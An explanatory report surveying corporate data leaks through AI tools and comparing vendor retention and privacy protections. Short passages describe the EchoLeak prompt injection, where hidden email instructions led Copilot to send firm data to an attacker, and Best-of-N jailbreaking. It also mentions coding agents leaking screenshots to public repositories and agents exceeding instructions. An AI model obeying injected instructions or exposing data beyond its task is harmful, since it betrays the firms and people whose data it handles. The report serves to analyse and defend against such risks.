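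Neither Amazon nor OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had leaked company secrets, though people often cite the lawyer's remark as proof that it did. Amazon did not answer the reporter, and OpenAI referred to its published FAQ. The lawyer did not describe the matching material. For ChatGPT to reproduce it from employees' prompts, OpenAI would have had to train on those prompts and release the updated model within weeks. An answer can also match internal material by coincidence. One employee in the same channel reported that ChatGPT had solved several of Amazon's interview questions for programmers, and correct solutions to a short coding problem tend to look alike whoever writes them.

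It is better documented that employees were pasting work material into AI tools. OpenAI promised to remove personal details from data it used, but Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, pointed out that a company's intellectual property would probably not count.

In spring 2023, one Samsung employee uploaded confidential source code to ChatGPT to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to have it write the minutes, according to Korean media reports cited by Fortune (2023). The engineers had not broken a ban, since Samsung had previously let them use ChatGPT to fix problems in code, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. Samsung restricted the use of ChatGPT in April and temporarily banned it in May.

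The documents reached OpenAI. At the time, the company said it trained on users' prompts and warned against uploading anything confidential, according to a Fortune (2023) article about similar restrictions at Apple. It is unclear whether other users of the chatbot received the information, according to Asia News Network's *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*.

Samsung could not change the settings on its employees' personal accounts, so it could only tell staff to stop. It also announced that it was building its own AI tool for them.

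### Shared links that strangers could find

Several chatbots have a "share" button that turns a conversation into a web page that anyone with the address can open without signing in. People tend to treat the address as private because they send it to only one or two others, but outsiders found a way to list the pages at three companies.

In July 2025, Fast Company reported that ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google results. Search Engine Journal counts over 4,500, some containing confidential work content, names and CVs. By default, a shared chat stayed out of search engines unless the user ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", but many users apparently misunderstood the box or ticked it by accident, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*. OpenAI removed the option within days. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it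 gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, uses the episode to show how hard it is to design privacy preferences. The episode also shows that an opt-in does not guarantee real agreement. European law requires an affirmative act of consent, such as ticking an empty box, but the people who ticked the box in this dialog still did not understand what they were agreeing to.

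Claude's shared chats had no such box. On 26 July 2026, a Reddit user showed that Google could find some of them. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* counts at least 200 conversations, and IT之家's *数百条Claude聊天记录被谷歌索引* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists internal project documents and staff appraisals among the contents. Since September 2025, Anthropic had used a standard file on its website to tell search engines not to read the shared pages. A search engine can still list a page it has not read if another site links to it. Anthropic had not added the "noindex" tag, which is used to keep a page out of search results.

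Anthropic said that nobody can guess the addresses, so a search engine could find a chat only if a user had posted the link in public (Horne, 2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*). Belfiore (2026), in *Anthropic assume l'indexation de vos conversations Claude par Google*, notes that the company presented this as a design working as intended. But IT之家 reports that Anthropic added the missing tag, which keeps pages out of search results, on the day of the Reddit post, and the results began to disappear. *When AI Assistant Share Links Become Public Exposure*, by the data security company Varonis, found that anyone with the address could still open shared pages, and that copies from several chatbots survive in web archives.

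Links made by Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, leaked through their web addresses, which began with the title of the conversation followed by a random code. When somebody opened a link, commercial services that record internet lookups logged the address in searchable records. The security company Claroc found more than 6,800 Muse links this way and opened a few hundred, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026). Most were mundane, but one was a workplace's staff holiday calendar for the whole year, which would help a fraudster impersonate someone who was away.

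Claroc reported its findings to Meta on 8 October and published them ten days later. It had no evidence that anyone had misused the pages. Meta paused the sharing feature. Employees can sign up for Muse and connect it to their email and calendars without an administrator's approval, so the employer of the people listed in a calendar may not have known that Muse held it.

### Files in public storage

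In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that an AI service called 302.ai had left a cloud storage area open to the internet, which customers' own settings could not prevent. The storage held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) reports that some of the files were business documents. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports no confirmed malicious access.

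A month earlier, Corvin (2026) reported in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* that AI coding agents, rather than people, had put more than 13,000 screenshots in public repositories. Some showed customer records or unreleased features, and the affected firms included Fortune 500 companies.

### The Asana connector

On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released a connector that lets AI assistants work with a customer's projects. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. On 4 June, Asana discovered a fault that could have let people using the connector see data from other organisations. UpGuard (2025), a security company, thinks the fault had been there since the release, which would mean about five weeks of possible exposure.

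Anything the connector's users could open in their own organisations was at risk, including task details, comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were involved, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). If the engineering firm had used Asana and its operations manager had linked an assistant to it, connector users at other organisations might have been able to see everything the manager could open. Firms whose staff never used the connector were not at risk.

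Asana took the connector offline as soon as it found the fault, but did not write to customers until 16 June. It had no sign that anyone had viewed another firm's data, but it asked customers to check what they had recently retrieved through the connector and delete anything that was not theirs.

The failure was in the separation between tenants, which customers cannot configure. Customers also had limited control over the connector. According to Asana's instructions, only its highest plans let administrators block AI connectors themselves. On other plans, a senior administrator has to ask Asana's support staff to block the connector's original version.

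### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A firm that uses Microsoft 365 can give an email or file a sensitivity label, a tag such as "Confidential" that other software is meant to obey. The label does not necessarily keep the material away from Copilot. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026), labelled content that Copilot skips in the Office programs may remain available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. To keep labelled emails out of Copilot's answers, an administrator can set up a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule that tells software not to process material with a given label.

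Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how Copilot Chat should handle messages labelled Confidential. The writer sent a message about an invented "Project Bunny", gave it that label, and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label.

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarizing labelled emails even though they had a policy meant to prevent this. The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. On 3 February, Microsoft published advisory CW1226324 to administrators, attributing the fault to a "code issue". By 10 February it was rolling out a fix. The wider public heard about the fault later that month, after the technology site Bleeping Computer reported on the advisory.

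Suppose the operations manager had emailed the Leeds memo to three directors with a Confidential label, and the firm had a blocking policy. In late January the manager asks Copilot to list unfinished business, and the answer mentions the office closure because a copy of the email is in Sent Items. A director who asks the same question gets nothing from the memo because the policy still works in the inbox. If the director had replied, the reply would be in the director's Sent Items, probably with the manager's text quoted underneath. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* also suggests that Copilot could presumably read whole threads, including incoming messages.

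Microsoft told the press that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". In the full statement, printed in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the company added that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but that Copilot had not behaved as intended. GMX reports that the National Health Service in England, which had posted the notice on its support site, told the BBC that the emails would have stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed.

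The reply is convincing about who saw the emails. Copilot showed people summaries of messages in their own folders, and no published account describes a stranger reading one. But the reply does not address why a firm sets up a blocking policy. The author of an email can always read it, so a rule that keeps Copilot away from it must serve another purpose. For example, a law firm might have promised a client that no AI system would process the client's documents. For that firm, the breach happened when Copilot processed the email, whoever saw the summary. Since Microsoft keeps copies of Copilot's answers, summaries from those weeks could also outlast the fix.

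Microsoft did not disclose how many customers were affected, and Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that the company was still investigating the scope when the news broke. Microsoft also did not explain at the time whether the fault had always been there or arrived with an update, so Copilot may have summarized confidential emails before the first complaints on 21 January. Office365ITPros points out that checking the Sent Items folder would have been an easy test. Its writer, a specialist in Microsoft 365 whose own tenant was affected, learned of the problem from a reader's comment.

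At every firm known to be affected, someone had labelled the emails and an administrator had written the policy, as critics of defaults recommend. Unchanged settings therefore cannot explain the result, and neither can loose permissions, because the permissions were correct.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions for the assistant. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the employee's questions, it could follow the instructions and pass information from the firm's files to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said no customers had been affected.

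Permissions offer little protection against this kind of attack because the assistant searches with the employee's access. An attacker could take more data through an employee who has broader access.

### Sorting the cases by cause

The table puts each case under the cause closest to the exposure.

| Case | Who could have seen the data | How it became known | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon staff, around the start of 2023 | OpenAI; other users only if it trained on the prompts | Press report on internal messages | Consumer account |
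| Samsung staff, spring 2023 | OpenAI; other users only if it trained on the prompts | Korean media | Consumer account |
| Asana connector, May to June 2025 | Other customers using the connector | Asana found it and told customers | Control that failed |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | An outside attacker | Security researchers | Attack |
| ChatGPT shared links, July 2025 | Anyone with a search engine | Press investigation | Loose permissions |
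| Copilot fault CW1226324, January to February 2026 | The owners of the mailboxes, through Copilot | Customers' complaints | Control that failed |
| Claude shared links, July 2026 | Anyone with a search engine | Reddit users | Loose permissions |
| Coding agents' screenshots, September 2026 | Anyone browsing public repositories | Outside research | Loose permissions |
| Muse shared links, October 2026 | Anyone searching lookup records | Security researchers | Loose permissions |
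| 302.ai storage, October 2026 | Anyone who found the storage address | Press investigation | Loose permissions |

Five cases came from loose permissions, two from consumer accounts, two from failed controls and one from an attack. An unchanged default was not the immediate cause of any of them. Some cases could fit more than one category. For example, the Muse calendar probably came from an employee's personal account, but better-designed web addresses would have kept strangers away from it even though the link was open.

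The Amazon and Samsung cases partly support the claim about defaults. OpenAI could train on what the employees typed because personal accounts allowed it by default. But the default mattered only once an employee had entered company material into a consumer service, and no evidence shows that training then exposed the material.

Six cases count against the claim. Chats on ChatGPT, Claude and Muse were private until somebody pressed "share", and on ChatGPT the user also had to tick a box. The Copilot fault affected firms that had changed their settings. In the Asana case, no customer setting controlled the barrier that failed, and EchoLeak required an attacker. The remaining two cases, 302.ai and the screenshots, are not evidence either way, because they concern where a vendor or an AI agent put files.

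System design explains these cases better than the rival explanations do. It accounts for Asana, EchoLeak and the Copilot fault, and for much of the trouble with Muse and Claude links. With those links, the form of a web address or a missing tag determined whether strangers could find a page that a user had meant for a few people.

### Leaks through trained models

None of these cases is confirmed to have passed one customer's data to another through a trained model. Amazon's comes closest, but the only evidence is one unexplained remark. Asana's fault may have shown one customer's data to another, but through a connector to live files, not through training. Researchers have extracted training text from models, but they worked mostly with public text or with models they had fine-tuned themselves.

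This offers only limited reassurance, because such a leak would be hard to recognise. If a chatbot gave a rival firm the landlord's maintenance price, the rival would not know where the number came from, and the engineering firm would never see the answer. The vendor could check for leaks, but it has little reason to publish a bad result.

Opportunities for such leaks have also been limited, because most business contracts rule out training on customers' text or leave it off by default. Atlassian began using customer data across its products only in August 2026, and a few months without a reported leak is little evidence about the risk of that kind of sharing.

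### What the reports leave out

#### Leaks that nobody publishes

Asana's is the only one of the ten cases that came to light because the vendor found the problem. Most of the others left traces that outsiders could find on the open web. A colleague who gets the old salary spreadsheet from Copilot leaves no such trace, and the engineering firm would have good reason to fix the link without publicizing it. European law requires firms to report many personal data breaches to their regulator, but those reports do not make the breaches public, and a client company's maintenance price may not be personal data.

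All five cases of loose permissions in the table involved material open to the whole internet. The table therefore contains no case of an employee finding an overshared file through a workplace assistant, although the retrieval experiments show how easily this can happen.

Surveys suggest that this is why the list is short. In a survey by Kiteworks, a data security company, 65% of organisations had discovered employees using unapproved AI tools with sensitive company data. Of those, 31% had found staff records among the data, which is about one in five of all the organisations surveyed. Kiteworks sells products for this problem, and its respondents may not be typical.

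#### What the press and databases select

Reporters favour famous companies and striking details. The two Samsung employees made international news, but they were probably not the only people who pasted code into a chatbot that spring. Tech Times UK headlined its article on 302.ai with private chats and support logs about sex dolls, which will attract more readers than invoices would.

The numbers also depend on the counting method. For the ChatGPT links, Search Engine Journal cites Fast Company's investigation for a count of about 4,500, while CPO Magazine attributes more than 100,000 instances to the same report. Neither figure separates business material from personal chats.

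Incident databases have these problems and others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026) is dated June 2026, although its text places the leak in 2023, so anyone counting entries by date would find an extra leak in 2026. The monitor's entry on the Copilot fault, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), attributes "privacy breaches" to the fault, which contradicts Microsoft's account.

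#### No denominator

A list of reported leaks leaves out firms that had none, so it cannot show which settings make leaks more likely. Suppose 900 of a vendor's 1,000 customers keep the default, 100 change it, and 1% of customers have a leak under either setting. Ten customers would have leaks, and nine of them would be using the default. The list would look like evidence against the default, although the default made no difference. To test whether the default matters, researchers would need the number of leaks and the number of customers under each setting, and vendors publish neither.

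A reported rise in uploads of sensitive data to AI tools may partly reflect growth in the number of employees using them. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% rise in employees' attempts to make such uploads. If the number of employees using AI tools had doubled that year, the average user would have made slightly fewer attempts. Security software may also have blocked some of the attempts.

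#### Defaults that work as intended

Incident reports record departures from what somebody intended, which biases them against the claim about defaults. When Atlassian began using the text of its Standard customers' pages on 17 August, the software did what Atlassian had announced. An administrator who never saw the notice might be dismayed to find out, but there would be no incident to list in a database. The Copilot advisory likewise covered only firms with a blocking policy. At a firm that had labelled its emails but had no such policy, Copilot could normally have summarized those emails before, during and after the fault, and Microsoft had no reason to issue an advisory about that.

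## Contract promises compared with technical guarantees

If a vendor promises to delete a firm's prompts after 30 days, the vendor still has them until then, and the firm has to trust it to delete them. If the vendor never stores the prompts, or stores them under a key it cannot use, the firm doesn't have to trust it as much. In 2026, Anthropic withheld zero data retention (ZDR) from its strongest models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then designed systems that let customers store the data themselves.

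### What zero data retention leaves out

Besides zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI offers approved customers Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep a customer's text out of OpenAI's 30-day abuse logs, and under ZDR OpenAI also ignores any instruction in the customer's software to store an answer. According to OpenAI's rules, functions that need to store data to work still do so under either arrangement.

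| What the firm's software does | Copy that OpenAI keeps in ordinary use, besides the abuse logs | Copy that OpenAI keeps under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text to the basic chat function | Normally none | Normally none |
| Sends text to the newer "responses" function | At least 30 days | None, or about 10 minutes for a task that runs in the background |
| Uploads files for searching | Until somebody deletes them | The same |
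| Submits a batch of requests to run later | Until somebody deletes it | The same |
| Fine-tunes a model | Until somebody deletes the data | The same |

Two smaller exceptions apply to the chat functions. OpenAI may hold an encrypted form of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours, to save computation when a prompt repeats. It also keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires companies to report such images.

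Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes similar exceptions and shows how a promise differs from a technical block. Besides ZDR, Anthropic has an arrangement for customers who handle health information under HIPAA. If one of those customers calls a function that the arrangement does not cover, Anthropic's servers normally refuse the request and return an error. Under ordinary ZDR, the servers usually process a request to a function that ZDR does not cover, and the function's own retention rules apply. For example, batches are kept for 29 days, and uploaded files are kept until they expire or somebody deletes them. Anthropic regards using such a function as choosing to give up ZDR for that data.

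Suppose the engineering firm has ZDR for an assistant built on Claude, and one of its programmers uploads the Leeds memo so that the assistant can search it. The upload works, giving the programmer no sign of a problem, and Anthropic keeps the memo. Under the HIPAA arrangement, the upload would have failed. A software update can have the same effect. Unless the programmer turns the feature off, recent versions of Anthropic's web search tool filter results by running code, which ZDR does not cover.

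Anthropic also enables ZDR separately for each organisation account, so a second account opened for a new project starts without it. The arrangement does not cover Claude for Excel or the chat interfaces of the Team and Enterprise plans. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even under ZDR.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

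OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but it stopped doing so when a court ordered it to keep them. This did not breach its contracts, because its terms allowed longer retention where the law required it, so affected customers had no claim against it for following the order.

Suppose two API customers sent the same memo to the same model, and only one had zero data retention (ZDR). The order required OpenAI to preserve the memo from the customer without ZDR, but OpenAI had nothing to preserve for the other. The order also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, although OpenAI did store their chats. Those customers were protected by the order's scope, which the court could have widened.

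OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep most of what it had already saved. In November, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered it to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million de-identified chats, and District Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

Even ZDR may not always keep data out of a court's reach. In 2007, in *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, a federal magistrate in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start saving visitor data that had only passed through its computers' working memory. A court could in principle order an AI company to start logging too, but that would not recover prompts from before the order took effect.

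### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. The rule changed nothing for customers whose data Anthropic already kept. Firms with zero data retention had to give it up when using the new models but could keep it for older ones.

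Anthropic had prepared the change for some time. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company had completed an internal report by 2 April on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops 99.5% of the variations, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A filter that keeps no record of past requests cannot detect that the same account sent all 500.

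Larger operations spread their work over several sessions and accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Anthropic also wants to detect people using a business customer's stolen login, and agents that exceed their instructions.

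The argument is right that a filter can compare requests only if someone has stored them. But the examples come from the company that wanted the data, and its announcements give no figures for how many attacks a 30-day record reveals that screening single requests would miss. The argument also does not show that the vendor must be the one storing the record.

#### How the rule's wording changed

In June, Anthropic wrote that employees could see a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. By October it had revised the page, now called *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (models Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards). The new version opens with the firmer statement that no employee can read retained conversations by default. It then gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when a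 reviewer may read them.

The exception to deletion after 30 days also widened, from data in a safety investigation in June to anything the automated systems had flagged in October. Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do, but a customer who read the page in June and relied on it would have had no reason to read it again.

#### How customers turn retention on

A firm with zero data retention (ZDR) that wants to use a Covered Model has to enable retention for a workspace, a subdivision of its account. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, only an administrator can do this, and the change takes effect once the administrator accepts additional terms in a dialog box, which supplement the firm's agreement for that workspace. An administrator can therefore suspend ZDR for one workspace with a few clicks, even though lawyers may have spent months negotiating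 it. The change does not affect earlier requests or other workspaces.

Requests to the model fail until the administrator acts. This default protects the customer, unlike the settings Microsoft turned on for Copilot customers who had not responded to its notices.

#### Amazon, GitHub and Microsoft

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Claude through Bedrock, a service for running models from several developers. AWS required customers to choose a retention mode called "provider_data_share" before they could use Fable 5 on Bedrock. At launch, customers could choose it only with code, because AWS had not yet built a settings page for it.

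Securosis, a security research firm, objected that many customers had chosen Bedrock to keep their data within Amazon's systems. It quoted Amazon's own warning that after opting in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". But Anthropic said on its June help page that data retained through Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment. AWS's later description in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* matches Anthropic's: AWS stores and processes the retained text and does not share it with the model's developer.

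On 12 June, three days after the launch, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US government export control directive. InfoQ (2026) noted that teams that had enabled sharing for their whole account now had to restore the zero-retention default themselves. The setting stayed on after they lost access to the one model they had enabled it for. Anthropic has since listed Fable 5 as generally available on Bedrock again.

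GitHub left Claude Fable 5 off by default in Copilot, and Microsoft reportedly limited its own staff's use of the model. Microsoft has lawyers who can examine a new model's terms, but a small firm that uses GitHub Copilot would have depended on the default.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system that it said would let it keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies, though both companies believe that detecting some risks requires looking at several interactions together. OpenAI argued that its staff do not need access to the text to do this.

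OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains the design. Suppose the engineering firm's assistant runs on an OpenAI model under this system.

1. An employee asks about Leeds. The assistant sends the question and passages from the memo to the model, and OpenAI's existing filters check that one exchange.
2. The prompt and answer go into storage that the firm controls and has set up beforehand.
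3. OpenAI's software examines related exchanges together and looks for patterns of misuse. No OpenAI employee sees the text.
4. If the software finds a pattern, the firm receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to take action against the account. The firm investigates in its own records.

A firm that thinks an alert is wrong can appeal and may choose to send OpenAI the relevant text. Sending it is voluntary, but a firm that has lost access to a model it depends on might feel it has little choice. A security company whose legitimate research triggered the alert would have to weigh its clients' confidentiality against getting its account back.

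In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Its staff would have no copy of the keys. The scheme excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and ZDR never applied to them.

OpenAI has since published a technical white paper and added the system to its retention options. Under its rules, OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for a particular customer after written notice. The customer's text then goes into encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages, and employees may not review it unless the law requires them to. OpenAI can instead keep text that its software flags and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

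OpenAI can therefore withdraw its ZDR promise to a customer one model at a time. The notice gives the customer a chance to stop using the model, which protects a customer that can switch easily more than one that has built its product on that model.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Many accepted the security case for keeping data but could not let another company hold it. Adding a company that stores client data meant notifying all their clients and changing contracts. Some also handled material, such as privileged legal documents, that only their own cleared staff may read.

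Under EFS, the customer creates storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log. Prompts and answers go there, and Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as work on biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security staff can retrieve the case from their storage or feed it into their existing monitoring tools, and they decide what to do.

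Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, and that nobody uses them to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google operates, the cloud provider rather than Anthropic runs the monitoring, and the data stays in that provider's environment.

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay for the storage and have to staff the review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security managers at regulated firms that they are now responsible for the queue of alerts. A bank has people for this, but the engineering firm, with perhaps one person looking after its computers, might leave alerts unread for weeks, including the alert that someone had stolen its login.

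#### Late 2026

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta in late November. Support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for offering models to programmers, was still to come. Anthropic must approve access, and completing the application form does not guarantee it.

In the meantime, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this as a temporary arrangement that the company may change or withdraw. The page lists six models that Anthropic has designated since June, the latest two on 9 November. Other models keep their existing terms, but Anthropic can add any new model it considers capable enough.

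By early December, Anthropic's documentation called the older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". Under EFS, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. The new arrangement replaces some of the old promises with technical blocks. Anthropic's servers reject batch jobs and will not run Anthropic's hosted agents for EFS customers, whereas under Legacy ZDR they usually accept such requests and store the data.

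This changes what zero retention means. Under Legacy ZDR, normally neither company has a record after the model answers unless the customer makes one, whereas under EFS and the main version of OpenAI's system, the customer holds a record. If one of the eleven Leeds employees sued the engineering firm for unfair dismissal, their lawyer could ask for that record. Firms that adopted ZDR to avoid creating such records would lose that benefit, but firms that only wanted to keep the data from the vendor would still get what they wanted.

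### Keys that the customer holds

With customer-held keys, the vendor stores the text encrypted, and the key stays in a service the customer controls. But a model cannot read encrypted text, so the vendor's software needs permission to use the key. Under OpenAI's setup instructions, customers can add their own restrictions as long as OpenAI can still encrypt and decrypt.

Such a key therefore does not keep the vendor's software away from the data. It protects against theft of the storage and lets the customer cut off access at any time by withdrawing permission. The key service can also log each use, and the customer can check that log without relying on the vendor. If the customer withdraws permission, it also loses the use of the stored data, and deleting the key makes that loss permanent.

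Some features stop working when customers turn on their own encryption keys. OpenAI lists several in its overview of the key system. Under EFS, customers who use their own key with a Covered Model lose Anthropic's option for answers in a guaranteed format.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on its way to a server, but the server has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing protects the data during that work with processors that keep a program's memory encrypted, so the people who run the server cannot read it.

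The customer also needs to know which program is running. When the program starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs the fingerprint with a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's software checks that the fingerprint matches that of a version the customer trusts before sending any data. This check, called remote attestation, gives the customer direct evidence about the vendor's software, which a contract cannot.

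In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads work on privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Every update changes the software's fingerprint, which attestation checks, so somebody has to decide whether to trust the new version. A vendor may update its software every week, and most customers would probably accept each version the vendor approved without examining the code, so in practice the vendor would decide.

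The hardware does not limit what the approved program does. If the program logs prompts, attestation will confirm that the logging program is running. The chips can also be attacked. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that reads secrets from the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors. It requires physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000. An outside hacker would find it difficult to get that access, but the operator of a data centre already has it.

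### Running a model in-house

A firm can avoid sending prompts to a vendor by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and running it on its own computers. The firm can check for itself that the server has no internet connection, and without one the server cannot send the Leeds memo outside the firm.

Running its own model is expensive for the firm, which has to buy or rent suitable hardware and employ people who can maintain it. It also can't run closed models such as Claude Fable this way, because their developers do not release the weights, and it has no vendor to sue if something goes wrong. Other risks remain. If the in-house assistant searches the firm's files, an employee who once opened the old salary spreadsheet can still find colleagues' pay through it. If the software logs prompts, the firm has to protect the log.

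### Differential privacy

The controls described so far limit who can read stored data. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what a trained model can reveal about any one record. A training method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

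The left side is the probability of a result when the record is in the data, and the right side uses the probability of the same result without it. ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping each record's influence on each weight update and then adding random noise.

Suppose the landlord's maintenance price has four digits, and a model that never saw the memo has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it. The table ignores δ and shows the highest chance the formula allows if the model trained on the memo. The last column shows the accuracy that Martín Abadi and colleagues achieved with small models trained to recognise handwritten digits in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

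| ε | e^ε | Highest chance of producing the price | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.02% | 90% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% | 97% |
| No differential privacy | No limit | 100% | 98.3% |

A vendor that advertises differential privacy with an ε of 8 may be promising very little protection. The ε value sets an upper limit on the privacy risk, and although the actual risk is usually much lower, the vendor guarantees only the limit.

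Differential privacy reduces quality more in language models than in digit recognizers. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained from scratch with differential privacy at an ε of 2. Google ran the usual 50-token extraction test and detected no memorized text, but it judged the model only about as useful as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

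Google's guarantee covers passages of 1,024 tokens each. If a fact appears in *k* passages, the guarantee weakens to *k* × ε. When ε is 2, the limit rises from 0.07% for a price that appears in one passage to about 4% for one that appears in three. At five passages the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee provides no protection. A firm's important prices appear in quotations, invoices and emails, so to protect them a vendor would have to treat everything from one customer as a single record, which requires more noise or many more customers.

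### Prevention and remedy

| Protection | What it prevents | Who can verify it | How it fails | What remedy follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to delete data or not to train on it | Uses that the vendor agreed not to make | The vendor and any auditor it admits | Breach, court order, exceptions, new terms | Damages, or ending the contract |
| ZDR | Later reading or seizure of the vendor's copies | The vendor and any auditor it admits | A function outside ZDR; flagged content; withdrawal by notice | A claim only if the vendor broke its own terms |
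| Customer storage with automated monitoring | The vendor holding a copy or having staff read it | The customer, for access to its own storage | Badly configured storage; alerts that nobody reads | The customer closes access and deletes the data |
| Customer-held keys | Reading stored data once the customer withdraws the key | The customer, from the key's log | The vendor's software misuses data while it has access | The customer withdraws the key |
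| Confidential computing | The operator reading data during processing | Anyone who checks the attestation | Attacks on the chip; an approved program that keeps logs | Repairs, but nobody can recall leaked data |
| Model run in-house | A vendor receiving the data at all | The firm | The firm's own mistakes | None from outside the firm |
| Differential privacy in training | A model revealing much about one record | The vendor, or researchers with access to the training | A large ε; one fact in many records | Training a new model |

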